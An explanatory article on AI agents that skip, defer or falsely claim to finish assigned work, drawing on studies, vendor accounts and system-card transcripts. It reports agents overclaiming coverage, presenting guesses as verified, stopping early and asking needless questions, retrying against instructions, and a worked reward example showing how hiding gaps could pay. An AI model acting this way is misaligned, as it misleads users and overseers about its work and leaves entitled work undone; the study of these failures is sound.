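# Skipped and deferred work in AI agents that economise on tokens or compute

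## How an agent run uses tokens, and what counts as skipped work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools to open files, run commands, search the web or edit code, and continues based on the results. People give agents long jobs, such as reviewing a set of documents or changing every use of a function in a program. Agents sometimes do only part of the job. They leave items out, put them off, or check a few and assume the rest, and some report the whole job as done. One suspected cause is the effort to save computing time and money. Everything an agent reads or writes uses both, and developers use training, settings and fixed limits to reduce that use.

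In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The experiment measured what agents did and what they reported, but did not test whether saving resources contributed to the unread files.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Writers use the word "agent" in different ways. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", while the software developer Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses the word only for the harness. Smyth and colleagues measured the model and harness together.

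Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a request to use a tool or a message to the user.
3. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
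4. The model reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model produces a message without a tool request, the run ends and control returns to the user.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates the same cycle with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first pass the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the code and the tests, and on the third it edits the code and runs the tests again. On the fourth it requests no tools and reports that all three tests pass.

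The run ends because the fourth response contains no tool request. The basic loop doesn't check the response against the assignment, so the run would also have ended if the agent had written the same sentence without rerunning the tests.

The harness can also end a run when it reaches a cap that developers set on the number of passes or the money spent. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two passes would stop the run before the edit, and the harness would return an error label instead of a closing message.

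### Why long runs are costly

A token is usually a short word or part of a word, and providers use tokens to count and bill the text a model reads and writes. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole history with each request, so the model rereads the early text each time.

Suppose the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each pass adds 2,000, for a tool request and its result. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first pass, 12,000 on the second and 108,000 on the fiftieth. Over *n* passes it reads

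10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

The total is 2.95 million tokens for 50 passes and 10.9 million for 100. The 50-pass run contains only about 110,000 tokens of distinct text. Going from 50 to 100 passes multiplies the number of tokens read by about 3.7, because the second term grows with the square of the number of passes.

Providers limit this with prompt caching. They store the computation for text the model has already processed and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. With caching, Bolin writes, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. But the match is fragile, and changing the list of tools during a run can break it.

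### When the context window fills

Caching saves money, but Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that cached text still occupies the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window holds 1 million tokens for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and 200,000 for older ones. Instructions, tool descriptions, files, tool results and the model's own output, including its reasoning, all count towards this limit. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which simulates a coding session with a 200,000-token window, the standing instructions take only 4,200 tokens. Files and tool results can take far more. With the round numbers above, the prompt would reach 200,000 tokens on the 96th pass.

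Performance declines before the context window is full. Anthropic calls the loss of accurate recall as the window fills "context rot", and its engineers describe it as gradual rather than sudden.

To keep a long run going, the harness can compact it by having the model summarise the earlier history and then continuing from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. Its developer documentation adds that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness includes with every request. This matters for skipped work because the assignment usually comes early. If a user lists 12 items in the first message and the summary refers only to "the remaining items", the agent may no longer have the list.

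Agents also save context space by starting subagents, which are separate model runs with their own context windows. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent's report on that work is then based only on the summary.

### The forms of task skipping

In an invented example, a developer changes a function, `get_price`, so that every caller must name a currency. She tells an agent to update the 12 places in the codebase that call it and to read the surrounding code at each place first. The agent has permission to edit all the files, and they fit easily in its context window.

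Task skipping means not doing part of the assigned work that the agent was able and permitted to do. It can take several forms, and each looks different in the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

| Form | What the agent does | What appears in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Passes over three places while working through the list | Nine edits |
| Deferral | Writes "TODO: add currency" at three places | Three comments in place of three changes |
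| Sampling | Reads four places, finds the same pattern and treats all 12 as alike | Four reads and a conclusion about 12 |
| Inference from a name | Sees a caller named `usd_total` and assumes that it handles only dollars | The name in a search result, but no read of the function |
| Stopping early | Writes its closing message after the seventh place | Five places that the agent never began |

Coverage is the share of assigned items for which the trace shows the required work, so it depends on what the user required. An agent that reads four of 12 places and then changes all 12 with one search-and-replace command has full coverage for edits but only one-third coverage for reading. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the model, which is a lenient standard. Their 67.9% figure therefore leaves out every run in which an agent read part of each file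 but none to the end.

An agent can also defer work by handing it back to the user. Lynch started a long task before going to bed and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a git branch (a separate line of work in a code repository). The unfinished work was obvious, but he had still lost a night's progress.

Researchers define stopping early in ways that do not quite match. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, a taxonomy of 36 kinds of agent failure, use the term for a run that ends before all logically required steps, without any explicit failure. They list separately the plan that lacks a required step from the outset. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal condition for what it calls premature termination:

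¬goalMet(output_last, endReq(*H*)).

Here *H* is the conversation history and endReq(*H*) is the set of finishing requirements in it. The condition holds when the last output does not meet those requirements. The definition works for a request like "update these 12 places", but it helps little with "improve this codebase", where the user has set no finishing point and nobody can count what is missing.

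*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) uses "premature termination" more narrowly, for an agent that writes code and exits without checking it. This accounted for 12.9% of the failed runs it analysed. Partial implementations accounted for another 42.2%. In these, the agent typically passed its own tests and submitted the work after skipping part of the instruction without saying so. Three researchers each examined 20 failed runs to set up the categories, and a language model then sorted all the failures. The percentages are shares of failed runs only, so they don't measure how often these problems occur across all runs.

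### Disclosure and cause

When an agent leaves a job incomplete, people often confuse whether it disclosed the gap with whether a wish or pressure to save resources caused the gap.

Comparing the trace with the agent's final report shows whether the agent disclosed skipped work. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete reviews into admissions, where the report discloses the gap, "omissions", where the report doesn't mention it, and explicit overclaims, where the agent claims to have read everything. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so they had an obvious place to mention a gap. Of 774 incomplete runs, 152 contained an admission, 213 didn't mention the gap and 409 claimed a complete review. The last two groups are silent skips and make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The researchers could count them without judging the agents' intent.

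*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead tests for what it calls false success, where the agent claims completion but the final state of the system contradicts that claim. An agent can fail this test without skipping anything if it makes all 12 edits but gets one wrong, and it can pass after skipping the reading if it guesses correctly.

The cause of a skip is much harder to establish, because the same trace can have several explanations. Suppose the agent updates nine of the twelve places and reports that it has updated them all. Its search may have missed the other three, or compaction may have dropped them from the list. The model may have been trained with a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens, and learned to stop early. It may also tend to wrap up when its context window seems nearly full, which developers call context anxiety.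 Only the length penalty and context anxiety would make the skip resource-driven in the ordinary sense.

Skipping work can save so many tokens that a reader might suspect an agent of doing it deliberately. With the figures used earlier and two passes for each place, the full job takes 24 passes and 792,000 tokens of reading. Covering only four places takes eight passes and 136,000 tokens, which is a third of the passes and about a sixth of the reading. But an agent that leaves work out by accident saves just as much, so the saving is not evidence that the agent skipped work to economise. A better test would be to give agents the same job under different budgets and see whether coverage changes.

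Smyth and colleagues made sure that the files in every scenario fitted into each model's context window, so the agents did not leave files unread for lack of space. A running count of remaining tokens is also unlikely to have made most Claude models skip work, since Anthropic automatically supplies one only to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The record of a session often doesn't show what caused a problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, labels each problem's symptom and cause separately. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify a task item by item. The agent reported 10 of 10 items complete, but the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing. The analysis labels the symptom as inaccurate self-reporting and the cause as "Cannot Determine".

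### What task skipping is not

An agent that lacks the necessary tool, permission or skill has not skipped the work. One way to check whether it could have done the missing part is to assign that part by itself. Smyth and colleagues ran a similar check before their main runs, confirming that a model reviewing the relevant files in isolation reported every defect they had planted. The distinction is less clear in long jobs, because context rot may make a model fail at the fortieth item when it could handle that item alone.

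Refusal means openly declining to do the work, often for safety reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews outright, and Smyth and colleagues judged it only on the other two. A refusal can also be a form of skipped work. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write texts of a requested length, records some models that declined because the text would be too long and others that called the task impractical and supplied an outline or summary instead. It does not attribute either response to an inherent limit of the models.

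Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to make evaluators underrate a model's abilities. The trace may look just like task skipping, because in both cases the model leaves undone something it could do. Sandbagging differs in its purpose, and an investigator would need further evidence of that purpose, such as a change in behaviour when signs of a test are removed.

Truncation comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for responses that ended naturally, hit their output limit or filled the context window. These labels identify many cut-offs, but a natural ending means only that the model finished writing, so the agent that stops after the seventh of 12 places gets the same label as one that completes them all.

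Work can also go unfinished partly because of the harness or service and partly because of the agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding runs in which a deadline stopped subagents before they finished required work. In another run, a rate limit interrupted a Claude Code subagent during a check, and the main agent neither restarted the subagent nor took over the check before time ran out.

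Users may also ask for less work. If the developer wants only two sample edits, the job is complete after two. If she asks for a short answer, the agent can write a shorter report but still has to edit all 12 places. Effort settings, which control how much reasoning and work a model spends on a request, make it less clear how much work the user has asked for.

### "Laziness" as a label

Developers and researchers often call these behaviours laziness. Lynch describes his lost night under the heading "Agents take any excuse to stop working". The word is convenient because you can use it without a theory of what went wrong, but that also means it doesn't explain the behaviour. Saying that an agent skipped three files because it is lazy only repeats that it skipped them and adds a human motive.

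The label also covers different kinds of failure. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for answers that omit required parts of a multi-part question, and *LIFEBench* uses it for refusals and partial attempts at long texts. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) calls a model lazy when it answers a simple question about an image wrongly even though it can describe the image correctly. Such an answer may be complete, so the cause of that error may not explain why an agent skips files it was assigned to read.

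## Recorded cases of skipped, deferred and falsely completed work

### The complaints about GPT-4 and Aider's benchmark

People complained about skipped work before agents could run unattended for hours. By November 2023, many ChatGPT users were saying that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version, was lazy. Digital Trends reported one user's list of mishaps, including queries the chatbot refused. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes a growing number of complaints about bad or incomplete answers, especially to requests for code.

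On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". One user asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, OpenAI said it did not mean that the model had changed itself. It said that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. OpenAI did not give a cause in either post.

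The developer of Aider, a tool for editing code with language models, built a test for "lazy" coding, which Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes as writing a comment such as "…add logic here…" in place of the code itself. GPT-4 Turbo did this only two or three times on Aider's existing set of 133 short exercises, on those with the most code, so the developer used a script to find 89 longer tasks in nine open-source Python projects. In each task, the model has to move a long method out of its class and turn it into a stand-alone function, which takes little more than cutting and pasting.

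A program then checks that the edited file is still valid Python, that the new function exists and is about as long as the original method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. The program measures length in units of code structure, which don't include comments, so a model can't pass by replacing the body of the function with a comment.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with Aider's usual editing format and left lazy comments in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, a standard format that marks each line as added, removed or unchanged, it passed 61% and left lazy comments in four. Aider's developer suspects that the format encourages rigour because diffs are usually read by programs rather than people. Popular tricks such as telling the model that the user had no hands, or would tip $2,000, lowered the scores.

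The pass rate is only a rough measure of laziness, and the number of lazy comments is a more direct one. A pass rate of 20% means about 71 failures, but lazy comments appeared in only 12 tasks, so most of the failures must have taken another form, such as an edit that Aider could not apply. The test shows that a model can leave out much less code when only the format of its answer changes. It can't show whether the model was saving tokens, because Aider varied the format and the prompts but not the number of tokens the model could use.

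In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it intended to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model scored better than the November model with the older editing format but worse with unified diffs, and seemed lazier overall. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024). In April, Aider (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision seemed much more prone to lazy coding than the earlier Turbo versions.

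### The 80-file review

It is much harder to notice that an agent never opened a file than that a function is missing from a single answer. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, an article for Fortune, Nolan (2026) relates a case she heard from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11.

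If the account is accurate, coverage was about 14% and the report explicitly overstated it. But the account is second-hand. Russell relayed the experience of a user the article doesn't name, and Nolan gives no transcript, date or model version. She also doesn't explain how the user counted the opened files. Claude Code can start subagents, so a user who checked only the main agent's tool calls would miss any files that subagents read.

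The story is still plausible, because Smyth and colleagues, who had the traces, found many such overclaims in their file reviews. Russell's example involves a real user and a larger job, but it provides no evidence about the cause.

### Missing tests at GitAuto

GitAuto sells an agent that writes software tests. *Our Agent Had the Checklist and Ignored It* (Nishio) describes a run in which the company's agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, had to write tests for a program that reads data files and writes to a database. A second language model checked the tests against a list of 41 requirements, which was also in the agent's instructions. The tests failed in the hostile input, security and error handling categories every time.

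The agent submitted nine rounds of changes without adding a test in any of those categories. In some rounds it reworded an existing check without changing what it tested. In others it added useful but more ordinary tests, such as one that combined all the program's command-line options. Nishio concludes that the agent was lazy, because the model can write all the missing tests in other settings.

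Nishio's account contains two other explanations. The checker reported only that the tests had failed and needed improvement, so the agent had to guess which of the 41 requirements it hadn't met. One of the failures was also the checker's mistake, because it had flagged a harmless file-path function as a security risk, and no new test could have cleared that failure. GitAuto has since made the feedback specific, used a stronger model as the checker and told the agent to move on after three failures without progress. Nishio gives no figures for how well these changes work.

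This is a vendor's account of a single run, in an article that recommends the vendor's product as the remedy. It is still useful evidence about the cause, because the agent used up every attempt it had. An agent trying to save tokens over the whole run would have done better to write the missing tests in the first round. This agent may have preferred the easiest edit at each step, but if so, that preference increased the total number of tokens it used.

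### Codex and impossible tasks

OpenAI tested Codex for false reports of completion before releasing it. Nolan's article quotes the finding as something Codex would "sometimes" do. The original statement, in OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), is limited to extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as a request to change code that did not exist. In early testing, Codex would "often" claim to have completed such tasks instead of disclosing that it couldn't.

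OpenAI then trained the model on situations of this kind. It altered real coding environments and generated artificial ones, for instance by leaving out files the task required. The training penalised the model for reporting results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging what was missing. The agent correctly reported that it could not complete the task in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15% before the training. OpenAI built the training situations and the test cases in similar ways, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

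These figures come from the developer's own measurements, so they are stronger evidence than an anecdote. But an agent asked to change nonexistent code has no work to skip, so when it falsely reports the outcome, saving tokens is an unlikely reason. The extremely difficult tasks are less clear, since an agent might give up on them to avoid a long search. OpenAI does not report the two groups separately.

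The result also suggests that developers can train honest reporting as a separate skill. OpenAI's method rewarded the agent for accurately reporting what had happened, whether or not it had completed the task. An agent trained this way might still skip work, but would be more likely to disclose it.

### Claude Opus 4.8 in internal use

The most detailed cases come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which includes excerpts from the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers used the model in their daily work before its release and flagged problems by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. The company published five examples to support its view that the model could not replace its researchers. Because it chose them as failures, they can't be used to estimate how often such problems happen.

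In one session, a user asked the model to watch a set of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and fix any failures in the automatic builds and tests until the changes were ready to merge. The model repeatedly said that it was "babysitting" the changes, but at various points it had not started a watcher, its subagent had already exited, or its watcher was querying the wrong interface and missing failures. Several times the user found problems that the model should have reported.

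When the user pointed to one of these failures, the model replied that its subagents stopped after a single exchange, and that it had treated "agent spawned" as "agent watching". It already had a note about this in its memory file but had not followed it consistently. About 1,200 turns later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it answered, "Honestly — no." A scheduled wake-up had lapsed when the conversation changed subject, but the model kept reporting in its summaries that the watch was running.

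The watching stopped because of the subagents' limits, the wrong interface and the lapsed wake-up, but these don't explain why the model kept reporting, without checking, that it was watching. Anthropic classifies the example as fabrication and as a failure to heed a correction.

In another session, which lasted three days, a user wanted to test a change to a billing system. The model was to run a scan and then check that the resulting billing figures were arithmetically correct. It dealt with expired credentials, server errors and broken builds until the scan succeeded. It then reported "Done", gave the scan's status and the number of findings, and asked whether the user needed anything else. It had not looked at the billing figures, which were the reason for running the scan.

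The report was misleading because it treated the scan as the whole task, although the scan had succeeded and every statement in the report could have been true. The model had understood the assignment at the start, and about 120 turns before the end it had offered to capture the billing record as the result of the test. Anthropic explains that the model "lost track of a key testing goal" but doesn't say whether compaction played a part.

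A third user asked for a sign in the Claude app to show which language the dictation feature was set to. The model added it to the main chat screen but left it out of the Claude Code screen. In its summary, it disclosed the omission, said that Claude Code had no language setting, and offered to reconsider. When the user asked why it had left that screen out, the model checked and found that dictation in Claude Code did use a language, so the reason it had given was false. The model said it had assumed the change should stay within the part of the app that the request pointed to.

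In the remaining case of skipped checking, a researcher doubted a note about which model had produced a set of transcripts and asked an agent to investigate. Its subagent could not settle the question and returned a guess marked as uncertain. The main agent checked some side details, presented the guess as fact and said it had verified it itself. The guess was wrong, and the researcher got the right answer from a colleague.

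#### Reports of early stopping

Anthropic also collected informal feedback from people inside and outside the company who tried Opus 4.8 before its release. Testers repeatedly complained that the model hesitated too much and stopped early, often to ask unnecessary questions, and that it sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic doesn't say how many such reports it received, but notes that earlier models drew similar ones. It adds that some of the feedback doesn't match its measurements. In its controlled tests, the model was more honest about its own coding work than its predecessors were.

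Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare the draft system card with the company's internal discussions. In its review, Mythos Preview mentioned a pattern, prominent in those discussions, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a matter of principle. It also mentioned evidence from Opus 4.8's internal workings that "suggest[ed] awareness of the shortcut". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

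If that evidence is sound, some of the early stopping was not accidental. But the review is a language model's summary of staff discussions and gives no details of the evidence. A model may also have some internal sign that it is taking a shortcut even when it isn't doing so to save tokens.

### How often agents stop early or skip checks

Individual cases can't show how common these failures are. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely used breakdown for systems in which several agents work together. The researchers defined 14 kinds of failure from six experts' notes on about 150 traces. Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely. The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model to apply the definitions to a collection that grew to 1,642 traces from seven systems.

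The shares changed considerably between the paper's first version in March 2025, which covered 151 traces, and the version of October 2025:

| Kind of failure | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Repeating steps | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 6.5% | 12.4% |

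The shares of all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, so the 6.2% in the first row is the share of failures found that were runs ending too early, not the share of runs that ended too early. One run can contain several failures. In a comparison with the human experts, the o1 model found 77% of the failures they had marked.

The last two rows show agents wasting tokens rather than economising. In the October version, repeating steps and not recognising when to stop made up 28.1% of the failures, more than four times the share of premature termination. The traces came from older models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers may have paid less attention to length in training.

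Cemri and colleagues mostly blame system design. Premature termination was frequent in AppWorld, where one supervising agent directs several others, and they suggest that the lack of a fixed workflow made the finishing point less obvious. They also found that agents assigned to check work often did so superficially, even when told to be thorough. In one case, the agents confirmed that a chess program compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that checked the result against the overall goal, one system's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same model.

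More recent studies use the same categories but don't really update these figures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for its own runs that match the October 2025 figures to the decimal, including 6.2% for premature termination. Two separate sets of runs are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so the paper can't count as independent confirmation.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) contains new measurements. Failures of verification or termination occurred in 58.8% of conversations between small open models, and in 53.5% after the models were trained to share information better. These figures are shares of conversations, while those in the table are shares of failures, so they can't be compared directly. The models are also much weaker than the ones people use for long jobs.

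*MASIF* (2026) covers 1,828 traces, but 1,048 of them come from the collection that Cemri and colleagues built. It is useful here mainly because it shows that counts made by language models can miss failures. Two people rechecked 45 traces that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already examined and found further failures in 11.

For current models, the reviews by Smyth and colleagues therefore remain the better guide to frequency, though they cover only one kind of task.

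### Whether saving resources was the cause

In several of these cases, the agent had only started a watcher, completed a scan or written a report, but it presented that step as though it had finished the task. People discovered the gaps by checking something other than the agent's account, such as the state of a build or the list of opened files. Nobody knows how many similar accounts went unchecked, and users have little reason to publish cases in which an agent did all the work.

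The amount of work a model skips gives some evidence about why it skipped it. In the billing session, the model had spent many turns repairing the scan and left out only the reading of the figures. Checking the dictation setting took it two or three turns once the user asked. Anthropic has a label, "Cheap verification skipped", for guesses that the model could easily have checked. An agent that weighed the effort saved against the value of the work would have little reason to skip such steps. A general habit of finishing quickly, learned in training, could still produce these omissions, because a habit need not depend on how much effort each omission saves.

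Skipping would have saved the most in the 80-file review, which is also the case with the least evidence. A trace might show whether the agent lost the list, misread the instruction or decided that 11 files were enough.

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions waste. While monitoring Opus 4.8, Anthropic found cases in which a server refused requests because there had been too many, and the model retried despite instructions not to. Its reasoning included the argument that stopping would "throw away good results". Concern about waste led it to do more work than its instructions allowed. None of the five published examples contains a comparable statement about saving tokens by doing less.

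The argument for a resource-driven cause therefore rests mainly on how developers train and configure models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with what users ask for. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, said that human graders had favoured long answers, which made models wordy and expensive, and that developers then overcorrected by rewarding brevity until some models did less than users had asked. The closest documented example is the decline of Claude Code in early 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to an attempt to make the model more concise. Neither Bengio nor Singhal offers evidence linking these pressures to the 80 files.

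## Why models may learn to stop early: length penalties and rival explanations

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely.

A length penalty in training favours shorter attempts. A model can shorten an attempt by wasting fewer words or by leaving work out. Bengio and Singhal suspect that training agents to economise makes them lazy. Whether they are right depends on how often models learn to leave work out.

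### How a length penalty enters the reward

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, published a formula for a length penalty. They were training a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning grew much longer as training went on. Performance improved as well, but the long reasoning was expensive, and they described the problem as "overthinking". Their method has the model answer each problem several times and compares the lengths of the answers:

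λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ as its length reward. A wrong answer receives λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise receives zero. If all the answers have the same length, they all receive zero. The training then multiplies the length reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for being correct. For four answers of different lengths, the formula gives:

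| Length in tokens | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4,000 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then with any weight below 2 even the longest correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The formula therefore gives the model no reason to guess quickly at a problem it could solve. But it penalises wrong answers only when they are long, so the training favours giving up early when the model is likely to fail either way. No length counts as short enough, because the longest answer still receives −0.5 even if all the answers become shorter.

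Du and colleagues found that the penalty could slow early training, so they first trained the model without it and added it later.

Other developers don't penalise long failed attempts more than short ones. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) applies its length penalty only to correct answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called AutoThink that lowers the reward as correct answers get longer and raises it as wrong answers get longer, which encourages the model to keep trying when it is failing. So a length penalty alone doesn't show that a model learned to give up, and developers of commercial agents seldom publish the formulas they use.

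Singhal's account of human graders who preferred long answers explains why developers wanted length penalties. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) offers some support for that part of his account. When the researchers trained a model without a length penalty, its final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. They interpret this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it. Removing a length penalty may therefore produce padding instead of more thorough work.

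### What the penalties do to accuracy and thoroughness

Singhal also claims that developers pushed brevity too far. Research on length penalties has found that this can happen, though mostly in mathematics problems.

With the simplest length penalty, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small amount for each token, and a wrong answer receives 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that combining length and correctness this way often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the question. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a fixed deduction for each reasoning step on a small model. The model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell severely, probably because the deduction discouraged the long reasoning those problems need.

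The same paper shows that a better-designed penalty can avoid some of the damage. A penalty spread evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens of reasoning. Varying the penalty from step to step gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, about a quarter fewer. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy to poor training methods instead of the penalty. The researchers kept a very simple penalty, which cuts answers off at a limit, and changed other parts of the training. They shortened the model's output by more than 70% and still got higher accuracy than earlier methods.

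At least one major developer has accepted some loss of performance to keep outputs shorter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that a length constraint in the reward limited the model's published results, and that performance improved when the developers removed it.

The harm also depends on how hard the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning mattered mainly for questions that a model answered correctly in more than a quarter and up to three quarters of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. If agents behave similarly, general pressure to be brief would do the most harm on tasks of medium difficulty.

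These experiments can't show whether a length penalty makes an agent skip files. A mathematics problem usually has one answer to check, and a model that reaches it in fewer steps has done the whole job. When an agent has 80 files to review, a shorter run may mean it never opened some of them.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closer, because it describes a model that could do its job without using its input. The model has to work out what a user is looking for and write a search query. A short run might mean that the user's intention was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query and ignored what it knew about the user. The length penalty applies equally to both. As training continued to push for brevity, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning before it could reliably base its queries on the input. An agent makes a similar guess when it infers a file's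 contents from its name without opening it. This evidence comes from a single short task, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a long list of assigned items.

### A worked example with 20 items

An agent could learn to skip work from a length penalty. In an invented training task, the agent has to fix 20 items. Each successful fix adds 0.05 to the reward, and each attempt uses 5,000 tokens. The penalty is 0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so each attempt lowers the reward by 0.01.

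| Type of item | Expected gain | Cost of trying | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success | 0.045 | 0.01 | +0.035 |
| 10% chance of success | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| Never checked by the grader | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

An attempt raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above 20%, which is the penalty of 0.01 divided by the gain of 0.05. If the grader never checks an item, attempting it can't raise the reward, whatever the chance of success.

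Suppose that 12 of the 20 items have a 90% chance of success, four have a 10% chance, and the grader never checks the remaining four. An agent that attempts all 20 uses 100,000 tokens and can expect a net reward of 0.36. If it attempts only the 12 likely ones, it covers 60% of the items, uses 60,000 tokens and can expect a higher net reward of 0.42.

A model can learn to leave items out without doing this arithmetic or intending to save anything. Some of its attempts in training will leave items out by chance, and if those attempts score higher on average, training makes leaving items out more common. The habit may persist when a user gives the agent a job in which the unlikely items matter most. For example, someone who asks for a security review may care more about a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw than about a dozen easy fixes.

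The agent also has to write a report. If it lists the eight items it skipped, and the list takes 200 tokens, the length penalty rises by 0.0004. Leaving out the list therefore scores slightly higher when the grader ignores the report. If the grader reads the report and deducts 0.1 for an admitted gap, leaving out the list scores about 0.1 higher, which is more than the 0.06 the agent gained by skipping the items.

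An agent scores higher on average by admitting a gap than by hiding it only if the grader finds hidden gaps and penalises them more heavily than admitted ones. If the grader finds a hidden gap in only a quarter of cases, the deduction for concealment must exceed 0.4. When training Codex, OpenAI encouraged honesty by rewarding the agent for correctly acknowledging what it could not do.

### Greenblatt's observations of Claude

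Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks incentives of this kind may explain what he has seen in Claude. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), he describes models that oversell their work, stop early, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that is hard to check.

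Greenblatt has also described the early stopping in more detail, based on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He suspects that other systems also stop early to some extent. He did not run a controlled study and gives no counts.

According to Greenblatt, the models skip significant parts of a task despite strong instructions not to, and give poor reasons for stopping. This happens most when he assigns a large job all at once instead of piece by piece, and somewhat more when the instructions are vague. But he has also seen it when the model only had to improve a number it could easily measure.

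In the most striking cases, he gave a model specific conditions for stopping. The model checked the conditions, found that they were not met and stopped anyway with an excuse. This happened after it had made no progress for a while, but it made more progress when he had it continue. He doesn't think the models are clearly aware of the problem while they work, but they often recognise that the behaviour is undesirable if he asks.

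Greenblatt offers five possible causes, all of them tentative.

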